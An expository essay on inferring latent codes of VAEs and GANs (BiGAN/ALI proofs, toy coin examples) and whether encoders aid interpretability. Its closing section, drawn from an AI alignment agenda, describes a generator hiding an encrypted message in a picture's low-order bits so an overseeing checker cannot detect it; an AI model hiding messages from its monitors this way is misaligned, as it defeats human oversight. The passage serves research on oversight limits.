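# Inferring the latent codes of generative models with encoder networks, and whether this helps interpretability

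## Generators, latent codes and the encoders that infer them

A generative model, today nearly always a neural network, produces new data resembling its training data, such as faces, handwritten digits or sentences. Many generative models draw a short list of random numbers, called the latent code, and use a network called the generator to turn it into a data point. The code is "latent" because we observe only the data point. An encoder, or inference network, takes a data point and produces either a code from which the generator could have made it or a probability distribution over such codes.

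Encoders are used for compression and image editing, but they also matter for interpretability, the attempt to explain in human terms what a neural network computes. If a model generates a face from a few hidden numbers, finding the numbers behind a particular face might help explain it. That depends on whether an encoder can find the right numbers and whether a person can interpret them.

A toy generator of faces might have a code of two numbers, one that turns the head from left to right and one that sets the length of the hair. The code (−1, 2) might then give a long-haired face looking left. Real generators have longer codes, and their training doesn't specify what each number should control, so a single number may well change pose, hair and lighting together.

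*Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (Kingma and Welling, 2013) describes generation in two steps. The model first draws a code z from the prior, p(z), which is the distribution of codes before any data is seen, usually an independent bell curve for each number in the code. It then draws a data point x from p(x|z), the distribution that the generator computes from that code. (Papers in this area often call the generator a decoder.) The posterior, p(z|x), is the distribution over codes that could have produced a given x. It has to be a distribution because a photograph may be consistent with more than one code. If the person in the toy example wears a large hat, the photograph determines the pose almost exactly but not the hair.

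### Why running a generator backwards is costly

Bayes' rule gives the posterior:

p(z|x) = p(x|z) p(z) / p(x), where p(x) = ∫ p(x|z) p(z) dz

Computing the numerator for one candidate code requires only running the generator once, working out how probable the photograph is given the output, and multiplying by the prior. The denominator is the total of that same quantity over every possible code. If the code has two numbers, trying a hundred values for each takes 10,000 runs of the generator, which is feasible, but if it has a hundred numbers, trying only ten values for each takes 10^100 runs. Trying codes at random instead of on a grid doesn't help much, because almost every random code gives a face unlike the one in the photograph and adds almost nothing to the total.

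Some generators avoid this problem. Paige (2025), in *Deep generative models with latent variables*, a Cambridge lecture, starts with a linear generator, which multiplies the code by a matrix and adds Gaussian noise. Both p(x) and the posterior then have exact formulas. If a deep network replaces the matrix, neither does. Even one nonlinear hidden layer can make the integral intractable, as Kingma and Welling note. Computing the posterior first doesn't avoid the difficulty. *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders* (Kingma and Welling, 2019) points out that the product p(x|z) p(z) is easy to compute, so knowing either p(x) or the posterior would give the other.

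The traditional approach is to approximate the posterior for each photograph separately, by choosing a simple family of distributions, such as bell curves, and finding the member closest to that posterior. Amortised inference replaces these separate searches with a single encoder, written q(z|x), which a developer trains once and then uses for every data point. *Learning Stochastic Inverses* (Stuhlmüller, Taylor and Goodman, 2013) describes this as doing computation upfront so that later inference is fast. Kingma and Welling's 2019 introduction credits the term "amortised inference" to *Amortized Inference in Probabilistic Reasoning* (Gershman and Goodman, 2014). The typical encoder outputs a mean and a standard deviation for each number in the code. For the face under the hat, a good encoder would give the pose a small standard deviation and the hair a large one.

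The idea goes back to the Helmholtz machine, which Dayan, Hinton and colleagues introduced in *The Helmholtz Machine* (1995). All but the simplest generative models can produce each pattern in exponentially many ways, so they proposed maximising an easily computed lower bound on the probability of the data. The associated training procedure, wake-sleep, has two alternating phases. In the wake phase, real data passes through the encoder, and training adjusts the generator to reconstruct it. In the sleep phase, the generator produces its own data, and training adjusts the encoder to recover the hidden values behind it. These values are always known because the machine has just sampled them. Kingma and Welling object that wake-sleep was inefficient and did not optimise any single objective.

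### The variational autoencoder

Training an encoder requires some measure of how far its answer lies from the true posterior. The usual one is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which for two distributions q and p is

KL(q‖p) = ∫ q(z) log( q(z) / p(z) ) dz

The KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. It is not symmetric. For example, the divergence of a fair coin from a coin that lands heads 90% of the time is 0.51 (with natural logarithms), and the divergence in the other direction is 0.37.

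The variational autoencoder, which Kingma and Welling introduced in 2013, trains a generator and an encoder together. The divergence between the encoder's answer and the true posterior is not itself computable, because the posterior is not. But rearranging Bayes' rule gives an identity, log p(x) = L(x) + KL( q(z|x) ‖ p(z|x) ), in which the remaining term L needs only quantities that the two networks can supply:

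L(x) = E[ log p(x|z) ] − KL( q(z|x) ‖ p(z) ), with z drawn from q(z|x)

The expectation is a reconstruction term, which measures the average log-probability the generator assigns to x when given codes sampled from the encoder. The divergence subtracted from it measures how far the encoder's distribution over codes is from the prior. L is smaller than log p(x) by a second divergence, between the encoder's distribution and the exact posterior. Since a divergence cannot be negative, L is a lower bound on log p(x), and the two are equal only when the encoder outputs the exact posterior. For a fixed generator, log p(x) does not depend on the encoder, so adjusting the encoder to raise L must bring its distribution closer to the posterior. To get usable gradients, Kingma and Welling write each sampled code as the encoder's mean plus its standard deviation times a random number from a fixed distribution.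 The random number does not depend on either network's parameters, so ordinary backpropagation can train both networks.

Training a variational autoencoder updates the encoder and the generator together. The gap between the encoder's approximate posterior and the generator's true posterior can shrink because the encoder improves, or because the generator changes until its posterior is one that the encoder can express. When an encoder is fitted afterwards to an existing generator, only the encoder can change to close the gap.

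Sharing one encoder also reduces accuracy. *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders* (Cremer et al., 2018) divides the encoder's total shortfall into two parts. The approximation gap arises because even the best bell curve may not fit the posterior. The amortisation gap is the further loss from using the shared encoder's bell curve instead of the best one for that data point. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, each gap made up about half of the shortfall. The amortisation gap was larger on Fashion-MNIST, a harder set of clothing pictures, and much larger on CIFAR, a set of small colour photographs. These results come from 1,000 images each for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST but only 100 for CIFAR, because optimising separately for every image is slow. A bigger encoder narrowed the shortfall, mostly by reducing the amortisation gap.

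A larger encoder does not always close the amortisation gap. *Amortized Variational Inference* (2023) proves that for some models no encoder can, however expressive it is. In other cases the encoder lacks the right input. In one experiment on sequential data, a relatively large network that received only the current observation could not close the gap, while a relatively small one that also received the previous observation did. The encoder's design also matters in *Three Costs of Amortizing Gaussian Process Inference with Neural Processes* (2026), which studies networks that infer a whole function from a handful of its values. In the simplest case it covers, the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/n for an encoder that averages over its n inputs, and roughly in proportion to 1/n² for one that also pools products of the inputs.

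### The generative adversarial network

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, dropped the encoder altogether. Their generator G turns a code directly into a data point, G(z), and a second network, the discriminator D, takes a data point and outputs the probability that it came from the training data. Their own comparison is with counterfeiters and police, each side improving under pressure from the other. Formally the two networks play a game over one quantity, which training adjusts D to increase and G to decrease:

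V(D, G) = E[ log D(x) ] + E[ log(1 − D(G(z))) ]

The expectation on the left runs over real data and the one on the right over codes from the prior. For a fixed generator, the best possible discriminator outputs p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_g(x)), where p_data is the distribution of real data and p_g that of generated data. An image four times as probable among real data as among generated data gets 0.8. Put this best discriminator back into the game and what remains for the generator to minimise is 2 JSD(p_data‖p_g) − log 4. JSD is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution with the midpoint between them:

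JSD(P‖Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M), where M = ½(P + Q)

The Jensen-Shannon divergence is symmetric, unlike the Kullback-Leibler divergence, as Ghojogh, Ghodsi and colleagues (2021) note in *Generative Adversarial Networks and Adversarial Autoencoders*. For the two coins above, it is 0.10 in either order. It is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so at the optimum the generator reproduces the data distribution exactly and the discriminator outputs one half everywhere.

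The convergence proof covers an idealized case in which the generator's distribution can change freely and directly, and it relies on convexity. Real training changes a network's weights instead, and Goodfellow's own *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) acknowledges that the proof does not apply to such training.

Even the ideal result concerns only the data. The code appears in the objective only through G(z), and no term encourages the generator to map different codes to different outputs. Goodfellow and colleagues warn of a failure they call "the Helvetica scenario", in which the generator maps too many codes to the same output. An encoder given such an output can at best report the whole set of codes that produce it, because the output doesn't identify a single one.

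Standard adversarial networks have no encoder. Dumoulin, Belghazi and colleagues (2016) saw this as the main drawback of these networks, which produced sharper images than variational autoencoders typically did at the time. In *Adversarially Learned Inference*, they proposed adding an encoder and having the discriminator judge pairs of image and code instead of images alone, an approach known as joint matching.

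### What "latent" refers to

Researchers use the word "latent" for at least three things, so readers can easily mistake a claim about one for a claim about another.

The sampled code is the z of the preceding pages. Ghojogh and colleagues call the space it comes from the latent space, although in an adversarial network the code is only the generator's random input. A particular code produced each generated image, so a researcher who recorded that code can check an encoder against it. For a photograph from a camera, a researcher can only ask which codes would make the generator reproduce it, because no code produced the photograph.

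Activations are the numbers that a network computes at its internal layers. Users don't normally see them, but anyone who has the network's weights and the input can compute them exactly, without inference. The open question is what they represent. Sparse autoencoders address this question by reconstructing activations from a small number of active features. Although they contain an encoder, it does not try to recover a code that a generator sampled.

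Concepts are properties that people recognise and can name, such as "smiling". Their link to the sampled code has to be discovered, because neither the lower bound nor the adversarial game contains a term that encourages directions in the space of codes to correspond to them. Paige shows that one can identify such directions in a variational autoencoder, and that moving a code along one changes the corresponding property in the output. Kingma and Welling describe the aim of unsupervised representation learning as factors that are "disentangled, semantically meaningful, statistically independent and causal". The coordinates of the usual prior are independent by definition, but this does not make any of them meaningful.

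Training an encoder to explain a model raises three questions. The first is whether the encoder can recover the code at all, and what must be true of the generator for that to happen. The second is whether recovery still works for large models. Language models are a difficult case because most are autoregressive (they predict each piece of text from the pieces before it), and Dumoulin and colleagues class autoregressive models as lacking latent representations. The third is whether a recovered code is a concept or only the list of numbers that the generator happened to use.

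## The view that matching joint distributions recovers the code

Two groups proposed joint matching independently in 2016. Dumoulin and colleagues called it adversarially learned inference (ALI). Donahue, Darrell and Krähenbühl, in *Adversarial Feature Learning*, called it the bidirectional generative adversarial network (BiGAN) and wanted an encoder whose output would help with recognising objects in images. Both groups argue that if training succeeds completely and neither network adds randomness, the encoder and generator are inverses. Encoding an image and running the generator on the result gives back the image, and encoding a generated image gives back its code. This is surprising because training never compares an image with its reconstruction, gives the encoder a generated image, or gives the generator an inferred code.

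In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues had already suggested a simpler way to get an encoder, which is to finish training the generator and then train a separate network to predict z from x. The generator can supply unlimited examples with known codes, much as in the sleep phase of the Helmholtz machine. Donahue and colleagues call such an encoder a latent regressor, and they object that it trains only on generated images. If a generator of faces never produces hats, the regressor never trains on them, and nothing constrains its output for a photograph of someone wearing one. The objection would not apply to a generator that reproduced the data perfectly, but they consider that nearly impossible for high-resolution photographs. In joint matching, the encoder trains on real images from the start.

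### The objective

There are two ways to pair an image with a code. One takes a real image x from the data distribution q(x) and attaches the encoder's output, giving (x, E(x)). The other takes a code z from the prior p(z) and attaches the image the generator makes from it, giving (G(z), z). The encoder pairs have the joint distribution q(x, z), and the generator pairs have p(x, z). The real images and the prior codes are given, so training has to get the encoder's codes and the generator's images right.

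The discriminator D takes a whole pair and outputs the probability that it is an encoder pair. The three networks play a game over

V(D, E, G) = E[ log D(x, E(x)) ] + E[ log(1 − D(G(z), z)) ]

Here E with square brackets is an average, as before, and E with round brackets is the encoder. The only changes from the ordinary adversarial game are that the discriminator also receives the code, and that training adjusts the encoder along with the generator to decrease V. (The ALI paper writes both the encoder and the generator as G with a subscript, and in a few places it swaps the subscripts.)

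### One training step

A single step of training goes as follows.

1. Draw a batch of real images from the training set and an equal number of codes from the prior. Donahue and colleagues use batches of 128.
2. Run the encoder on every real image and the generator on every code, so that there is one batch of encoder pairs and one of generator pairs.
3. Run the discriminator on all the pairs, and estimate V by averaging log D over the encoder pairs and log(1 − D) over the generator pairs.
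4. Change the discriminator's weights slightly in the direction that raises V.
5. Change the weights of the encoder and the generator slightly in the direction that lowers V.

In the last step, backpropagation reaches the encoder through the discriminator's code input and the generator through its image input, and the discriminator is the only connection between the two networks. Suppose the encoder gives faces looking straight ahead codes whose first number is about 0.8, while the generator draws such faces from codes whose first number is about 0.2. The discriminator can use this mismatch to tell the two kinds of pair apart. Its gradient then moves the first number of the encoder's output for these faces down towards 0.2. It also makes the faces that the generator draws from codes with a first number of about 0.8 look more nearly straight ahead. Both changes reduce the mismatch, even though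 neither network has processed the other's output.

In practice both groups alter the objective that trains the encoder and the generator. Early in training the discriminator is nearly always right, and V becomes almost flat. The discriminator computes its output by squeezing an unbounded score into the range from 0 to 1. If it outputs 0.01 for a generator pair, the slope of log(1 − D) with respect to that score has a size of only 0.01, so the generator hardly changes. The remedy is to swap the labels and have the encoder and generator maximise

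E[ log(1 − D(x, E(x))) ] + E[ log D(G(z), z) ]

The same pair now gives a slope of 0.99, and the fixed points of the game are unchanged. Donahue and colleagues also updated all three networks at once instead of alternating, which saved computation and made little difference to learning.

Training a variational autoencoder with its lower bound requires formulas for its probabilities, whereas joint matching needs only samples. Dumoulin and colleagues point out that the encoder can therefore represent a posterior of any shape, while a typical variational autoencoder is limited to a Gaussian. However, gradients must pass through the samples, so the method does not apply directly to discrete codes or discrete data such as text.

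### Why the pairs must match

The proof begins by asking which discriminator is best for a given encoder and generator. Take one pair (x, z), and write q for its probability among encoder pairs and p for its probability among generator pairs. It contributes

q log D + p log(1 − D)

to V. The slope of this expression in D is q/D − p/(1 − D), which is zero when q(1 − D) = pD, that is, when D = q/(q + p). Below that value the slope is positive and above it negative, so this is the maximum. If the discriminator is free to take a different value at every pair, the best one is therefore

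D*(x, z) = q(x, z) / (q(x, z) + p(x, z))

Now put D* back into V to see what remains for the encoder and the generator to minimise:

C(E, G) = E_q[ log( q/(q + p) ) ] + E_p[ log( p/(q + p) ) ]

The subscripts show which kind of pair each average runs over. Let m = ½(q + p) be the midpoint of the two distributions. Since q + p = 2m, the logarithm on the left equals log(q/m) − log 2, and the one on the right equals log(p/m) − log 2. The average of log(q/m) over encoder pairs is KL(q‖m) by definition, and the average of log(p/m) over generator pairs is KL(p‖m). Half the sum of these two divergences is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, so

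C(E, G) = KL(q‖m) + KL(p‖m) − 2 log 2 = 2 JSD(q‖p) − log 4

This is the 2014 result for ordinary adversarial networks with pairs in place of images. The loss reaches its minimum, −log 4 or about −1.386, only when encoder pairs and generator pairs have exactly the same distribution. (When the encoder and generator are deterministic, the pairs lie on a thin surface where ordinary densities don't exist. Donahue and colleagues handle this by stating the proof in terms of a Radon-Nikodym derivative, which generalises the ratio of two densities.)

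If q(x, z) = p(x, z) for every image x and code z, then summing over all codes gives q(x) = p(x), so real and generated images have the same distribution. Dividing the joint distributions by this shared distribution gives the new result about the code, q(z|x) = p(z|x). The encoder's distribution over codes is then the generator's true posterior, obtained without computing the integral in Bayes' rule.

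### A coin as the code

In the smallest possible example, the code z is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the generator has G(0) = a and G(1) = b. The real data consists of a and b in equal numbers, so the generator is already perfect. Gradient training would not work on such a discrete code, but the loss of any encoder is easy to calculate. For each encoder, the table gives the probability of each pair and the loss against the best possible discriminator for that encoder.

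| Source of the pairs | (a, 0) | (a, 1) | (b, 0) | (b, 1) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generator | ½ | 0 | 0 | ½ | |
| Correct encoder | ½ | 0 | 0 | ½ | −1.386 |
| Encoder that picks 0 or 1 at random | ¼ | ¼ | ¼ | ¼ | −0.955 |
| Swapped encoder | 0 | ½ | ½ | 0 | 0 |

With the correct encoder, D* is one half on both pairs that occur, and the loss is log ½ + log ½ = −1.386.

With the random encoder, the pair (a, 0) has probability ¼ among encoder pairs and ½ among generator pairs, so D* is ¼ / (¼ + ½) = ⅓. The same holds for (b, 1). The generator never produces (a, 1) or (b, 0), so D* is 1 for those pairs. Half of the encoder pairs therefore contribute log ⅓ and the other half contribute log 1, which averages to −0.549. Every generator pair contributes log(1 − ⅓), which is −0.405. The total is −0.955 after rounding.

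The swapped encoder produces only pairs that the generator never produces, so the best discriminator is right every time and the loss is 0, its worst possible value.

More generally, an encoder that gives the right code with probability r has a loss of r log( r/(1 + r) ) − log(1 + r). The slope is log( r/(1 + r) ), which is negative for every r, so any increase in accuracy lowers the loss. At 90% accuracy, the loss is −1.314.

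All three encoders output 0 and 1 equally often, so a discriminator given only the codes could not tell them apart, and neither could one given only the images. The survey *Generative AI in Depth* (2025) describes joint matching as forcing the encoder's codes to be indistinguishable from the prior. This is true at the optimum, but it is too weak a condition to recover the code, since the swapped encoder satisfies it too. Only the pairs contain information about which code belongs to which image.

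The example keeps the generator fixed, but joint matching trains it too. The swapped encoder then works just as well if the generator is also swapped, with G(0) = b and G(1) = a. *ALICE* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2017) works through a toy problem with two images and two codes and finds that both pairings are optimal. So are random mixtures of the two, in which the code may carry no information about the image. "Recovering the code" must therefore mean recovering the code that this particular generator uses. Another training run could learn the opposite pairing, because the objective favours neither.

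### Why the two networks invert each other

When the joint distributions match, the encoder gives the posterior over codes. If both networks are deterministic, they also invert each other. Donahue and colleagues first argue this informally. Every pair (x, z) that the discriminator receives comes either from the encoder, so z = E(x), or from the generator, so x = G(z). If a pair satisfies only one of these equations, a perfect discriminator can identify its source with certainty. A pair whose source it can't identify must therefore satisfy both, and substituting one equation into the other gives x = G(E(x)) and z = E(G(z)).

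The formal proof is a short argument by contradiction.

Let R be the set of real images x that the two networks fail to reconstruct, meaning G(E(x)) ≠ x. Let S be the set of encoder pairs (x, E(x)) with x in R. An encoder pair is in S exactly when its image is in R, so S has the same probability under the encoder's distribution as R has under the data distribution.

At the optimum the two distributions over pairs are equal, so generator pairs must fall into S with that same probability. For a generator pair (G(z), z) to be in S, the encoder must map its image to its code, so E(G(z)) = z, and reconstruction must fail on that image, so G(E(G(z))) ≠ G(z). Substituting z for E(G(z)) in the second condition gives G(z) ≠ G(z), which is impossible. No generator pair is in S, so S has probability zero, and so does R.

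The same argument with the roles reversed shows that E(G(z)) = z "almost everywhere", meaning for all codes except a set of probability zero. Dumoulin and colleagues sketch this proof too, and refer to the BiGAN paper for the full version.

The theorem describes a perfect match between deterministic networks but does not guarantee that a given generator allows one. A generator that sends two equally likely codes to the same image has no deterministic inverse, so no deterministic encoder can reach the minimum.

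Donahue and colleagues extend the result to an encoder that takes a larger image than the generator can produce. When the method was new, generators worked poorly at high resolutions, but an encoder could benefit from the extra detail. The discriminator receives a shrunken copy of the real image together with the code that the encoder computed from the full-size image. At the optimum, running the generator on that code reproduces the shrunken copy.

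### An autoencoder that accepts only exact matches

An autoencoder trains an encoder and a generator to reproduce each input, and usually measures the error by the squared difference between pixels. Donahue and colleagues show that joint matching has a hidden term of the same kind. For deterministic networks and the best discriminator, the loss can take the form

C(E, G) = E[ 1{G(E(x)) = x} log D*(x, E(x)) ] + E[ 1{E(G(z)) = z} log(1 − D*(G(z), z)) ]

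The symbol 1{…} equals 1 when the statement in the braces is true and 0 when it is false. (The full theorem also requires that E(x) be a code the prior could produce and that G(z) be an image that could occur in the data.) Both logarithms are negative wherever the symbol equals 1, so an image or code that comes back from the round trip unchanged lowers the loss, and one that comes back changed contributes nothing. In the coin example, every image and code comes back unchanged with the correct encoder, so each half of the formula equals −log 2. The loss is 0 with the swapped encoder, because every a comes back as b.

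According to Donahue and colleagues, an advantage of this loss is that it requires no assumptions about the data. Squared pixel error treats images as similar when their pixel values are close, so it can heavily penalise a one-pixel shift that a person would barely notice, but hardly penalise a small change to the eyes that makes a face look like someone else. An exact-match loss has no built-in measure of similarity, so anything the model learns about the structure of images has to come from the discriminator.

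The disadvantage is that the loss under a perfect discriminator doesn't measure how close an encoder's codes are to the right ones. If a perfect pair of networks uses lists of real numbers as codes, adding 0.001 to one number in every code that the encoder outputs leaves no encoder pair that coincides with any generator pair. A perfect discriminator can then separate them all, and the loss jumps from −1.386 to 0, the score of the swapped encoder. This problem doesn't appear in the coin example because an encoder for a coin can improve by being right more often, whereas an encoder for real-valued codes has to improve by making smaller errors.

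Later models often restore an explicit reconstruction term. Li and colleagues penalize how uncertain the image remains once the code is known, and show that an ordinary reconstruction loss is an upper bound on that uncertainty. *Attractive and Repulsive Perceptual Biases Naturally Emerge in Generative Adversarial Inference* (2025) uses an encoder, a generator and a discriminator to model human perception, and its objective adds a weighted reconstruction loss to the adversarial loss.

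### What a stochastic encoder adds

The encoder in BiGAN is deterministic and gives one code per image. In ALI it is stochastic and samples its code as a variational autoencoder's encoder does. The result that the loss is 2 JSD − log 4 holds for both, but the inversion theorem and the exact-match formula require deterministic networks.

When two codes produce the same image, as when a hat hides the length of someone's hair, only a stochastic encoder can recover the right distribution over codes. If the coin example is changed so that G(0) and G(1) are both a, an encoder that always outputs 0 has a loss of −0.955. One that outputs 0 and 1 with equal probability reaches the minimum loss, −1.386, because both codes are equally likely given the image. This random choice was a mistake in the original example, but here it matches the posterior exactly. Reporting a single code would suggest more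 certainty than the image supports.

Dumoulin and colleagues found that using a stochastic encoder instead of a deterministic one made little difference when the image was a deterministic function of the code, because the stochastic encoders tended to become deterministic during training. They considered it critical to allow a stochastic encoder when the generator was also stochastic.

### The predicted code as a free label

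Even an exact inverse would do little for interpretability if people couldn't make sense of the code. The argument that they can rests on earlier work with ordinary adversarial networks. In *Unsupervised Representation Learning with Deep Convolutional Generative Adversarial Networks*, Radford, Metz and Chintala (2015) trained a generator, without labels, on about 350,000 faces cropped from photographs on the web. They then selected generated faces that showed a particular property and did arithmetic on the codes that had produced them.

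In the best-known case, described by Ghojogh and colleagues, the code for a man without glasses is subtracted from the code for a man with glasses, and the code for a woman without glasses is added. The generator turns the result into a woman with glasses. The subtraction is meant to remove what the two men have in common and leave a direction that stands for glasses. Radford and colleagues found that the arithmetic was unstable with one face of each type but worked consistently when they averaged the codes of three. That would make sense if averaging cancels accidental differences between individuals, such as lighting or hairstyle. The same arithmetic on pixels gave only a noisy overlay of faces. Radford and colleagues also took the direction from the average code of faces looking left to the average code of faces looking right, and found that moving random codes along it reliably turned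 the heads. They judged these results by eye and did not count how often the arithmetic fails.

Radford and colleagues could do this only because they had generated the faces and so knew their codes. They had no code for a photograph of a real person. An encoder would supply one, and the glasses direction would then apply to photographs too. If generated faces with glasses score around 1.5 along that direction, faces without them score around −0.5, and the encoder's code for a new photograph scores 1.4, the person in it is probably wearing glasses. A researcher could also encode a photograph, move its code along the pose direction, and see what image the generator produces.

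Donahue and colleagues argue by analogy with supervised learning. A network trained to predict labels such as "dog" or "bicycle" learns features that are useful for many other visual tasks, but people have to write the labels. A network can also be trained to predict the code z from an image, so they suggest that the code may serve as a "label" that came "for free". If some directions in the code track properties such as glasses, the network can predict the code accurately only by responding to those properties.

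They put this forward as a hypothesis about features for recognition. Using it for interpretability takes a further step, because a feature can help a classifier without making sense to a person. The step is plausible for a direction like glasses, which someone has already inspected and named. Labelling such a direction takes little work, since the generator needs no labelled training data and a person can learn what the direction means by looking at a handful of generated faces. We would also learn something about the model, not just the photograph, because the code would give the values from which this generator makes that image.

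### Premises

The inversion theorem applies only at the global optimum. Donahue and colleagues acknowledge that training might never reach it, because the loss is not convex and gradient steps can settle elsewhere. Their own trained networks were only approximate inverses. The theorem does not bound the error of an encoder that falls slightly short of the optimum. The shift of 0.001 shows that a bound based on the ideal loss would be hard to get, since a tiny error in the code can raise that loss as much as a complete failure does.

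The proofs also need an unlimited discriminator, one that can take the best value at every pair separately. A real discriminator has a fixed number of weights and trains on a finite set of images. *Theoretical Limitations of Encoder-Decoder GAN architectures* (Arora, Risteski and Zhang, 2017) proves that when the discriminator's size is bounded, the objective can be close to its optimum even though the codes are essentially noise. Making the discriminator stronger does not easily solve this, because a perfect one gives the generator no gradient to learn from, as Donahue and colleagues note for ordinary adversarial networks. Training works because the discriminator is imperfect and responds gradually to near misses, a case the proofs do not cover.

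Finally, the codes must already carry meaning. As in the ordinary adversarial game, V does not reward readable codes, and the proofs would still hold for a generator whose code was an arbitrary serial number for each image. Joint matching can at best extend to photographs whatever meaning the generator's code has, so evidence for that meaning must come from elsewhere. The pictures of glasses and turning heads are such evidence, but they come from a generator trained without an encoder. In BiGAN and ALI, the generator changes together with the encoder, so its code could be organised differently.

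## The view that only reversible generators allow it

The inversion theorem applies only to an encoder and generator that already match perfectly. For some generators, the inverse may be too hard for any encoder to compute, and the theorem doesn't rule this out. Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues raised this objection in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2016), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. AI alignment is the study of how to make AI systems act as their operators intend.

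They wanted to train a system to imitate a person answering questions, because doing what a trusted person would have done, given time to think, might be a safer goal than anything a programmer could write down. The system learns from one person's answers to a large set of questions, and has to produce answers that this person might have given. An answer corresponds to an image in the earlier examples, and the latent code is the list of random choices the system makes while producing the answer.

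Taylor and colleagues consider both kinds of generative model for this job. They find variational autoencoders particularly promising but point to "a fairly strict limitation". A variational autoencoder can efficiently imitate a person only by using "reversible" algorithms, while an adversarial model can in principle use any algorithm. They state this claim in one sentence, citing Stuhlmüller and colleagues, and give no proof.

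### Reversible computation

A random computation is reversible if there is an efficient way to guess its random choices from its output, with the right probabilities. A variational autoencoder needs a reversible generator because training scores the generator on real answers. Computing the lower bound for a person's answer requires the encoder to supply random choices that would lead the generator to the same answer. If the encoder can't find any, the reconstruction term is very low, and the generator scores badly even if it imitates the person perfectly. Ordinary adversarial training doesn't have this problem because it only runs the generator forwards.

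Cryptographers have also studied this property, by defining functions that are hard to reverse. *Inaccessible Entropy I* (2020) gives the standard definition of a one-way function, which is easy to compute but hard to invert, meaning that every efficient algorithm has only a negligible chance of finding an input that leads to a given output. It also defines a weaker notion, the distributional one-way function, where the hard task is to pick at random among all the inputs that lead to an output. This can be hard even when finding a single input is easy. A reversible computation is one that is not one-way even in this weaker sense.

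Impagliazzo and Luby proved in 1989 that if ordinary one-way functions don't exist, distributional ones don't either. *Average-Case Complexity* applies their result to a program that turns random bits into a sample. If there are no one-way functions, then for most samples an efficient algorithm can recover random bits that would have produced them, with nearly the right probabilities. *Computational Two-Party Correlation* (2021) restates the result: any efficiently computable function either can be turned into a one-way function or has an efficient random inverter, at least for infinitely many input lengths. So whether some efficient generators are irreversible depends on whether one-way functions exist. Nobody has proved that they do, but modern cryptography relies on their existence.

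### Learning to run a model backwards

Stuhlmüller and colleagues work with Bayesian networks, which describe a random process as a graph where each variable depends directly on a few others. One of their examples models how bright a surface looks. The process draws the surface's illumination and reflectance, which together determine its luminance, and then adds noise to give an observation. The task is to infer the illumination and reflectance from the observation alone.

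Their method reverses the arrows. An inverse network for this example could sample the luminance given the observation, then the reflectance given the luminance, then the illumination given both. The last step needs both because a less reflective surface needs more light to reach the same luminance. Each of these conditional distributions is a "stochastic inverse".

Learning them is simple in principle. A researcher runs the original network forwards many times, records every variable, and estimates each inverse from the records. If the variables take only a few values, the researcher can do this by counting, for example, how many of the runs with high luminance had low reflectance. For continuous variables, the researcher looks up the most similar recorded runs instead.

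The estimates converge to the true inverses as the number of runs grows. Until then they are biased, so Stuhlmüller and colleagues use them only to propose values, and an accept-or-reject step corrects the errors. They compared this method with Gibbs sampling, which changes one variable at a time, on 216 networks of up to 500 variables. The results varied between types of network, but the learned proposals often helped. On a grid of 120 variables, proposals that changed up to 20 variables at once did worse than Gibbs sampling with little training data but sped up inference with more.

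The convergence theorem does not bound the number of runs needed. If a network multiplies two secret primes of several hundred digits each, counting helps only when an earlier run has produced the same product, which in practice will never happen. Stuhlmüller and colleagues had a milder version of this problem when some variables almost determined others, because Gibbs sampling could not supply usable training samples. They loosened the network until every probability lay between 0.2 and 0.8, learned inverses for that version, and used them to learn inverses for a slightly stricter one, repeating this until they got back to the original. Networks with many deterministic dependencies were still challenging.

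### Merged codes, missing data and costly inverses

A generator can be hard to invert because it maps different codes to the same output, because it never produces the data point in question, or because the inverse takes too long to compute. Taylor and colleagues' objection concerns only the third problem, but it is easy to confuse with the other two.

The generator G(z) = z², where z comes from a bell curve centred on zero, merges codes. The output 4 comes from either 2 or −2, and the posterior gives each a probability of one half. As in the earlier example of two codes that give the same image, a deterministic encoder can't express this. If training minimises its average squared error on the code, it outputs 0, from which the generator produces 0 instead of 4. A stochastic encoder can take the square root and choose either sign with equal probability. The generator is therefore reversible,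 although it isn't injective (it sends different codes to the same output).

The coin also has to be weighted according to the prior. If the prior were a bell curve centred on 1 with standard deviation 1, the code 2 would be about 55 times as probable as −2, and a correct encoder would output 2 about 98% of the time. A typical variational autoencoder can't do this either, because its encoder outputs a single Gaussian, which can't have separate peaks at 2 and −2.

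The same generator never outputs a negative number, so no code produces −3. Bayes' rule then gives zero divided by zero, so the posterior is undefined. As with the photographs of hats, an encoder will still output some code for −3. The generator's closest output is 0, which it produces from the code 0. Adding Gaussian noise to the output makes the posterior defined again, but it mostly describes how an improbably large amount of noise could have turned a number near 0 into −3. A better encoder can't fix this, because the problem is in the generator.

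A generator that draws two primes, lists the smaller one first, and outputs their product is injective, because different codes never give the same product. Dividing 10403 by each prime in turn succeeds at the 26th attempt and gives 101 × 103. Each extra digit in the primes makes this search roughly ten times as long but hardly slows down the multiplication. Faster ways to factor exist, but no known method for ordinary computers is practical for well-chosen primes of several hundred digits. The posterior puts all its probability on a single pair, but for primes that large we can't compute which pair it is. A stochastic encoder doesn't help, because the only uncertainty is about the result of the calculation.

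### Why it matters for oversight

An adversarial imitator can use irreversible computations, but it can also differ from the person it imitates in ways that its discriminator can't detect. Taylor and colleagues give the example of a system that writes novels. The system may easily be able to copy a novel and reword it, and even a much more intelligent reader may have trouble spotting the copy.

In their clearest case, one system generates pictures of cats and another checks them for hidden messages. The generator encrypts a message with a third party's public key and stores it in the picture's lowest-order bits, where a normal picture would have random values. Without the private key, the checker can't distinguish the encrypted message from random bits, however intelligent it is. Arbital's *Informed oversight*, a page from a reference site on AI alignment, notes that in such a case there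 may be a short proof that an output is bad but no short proof that it is good.

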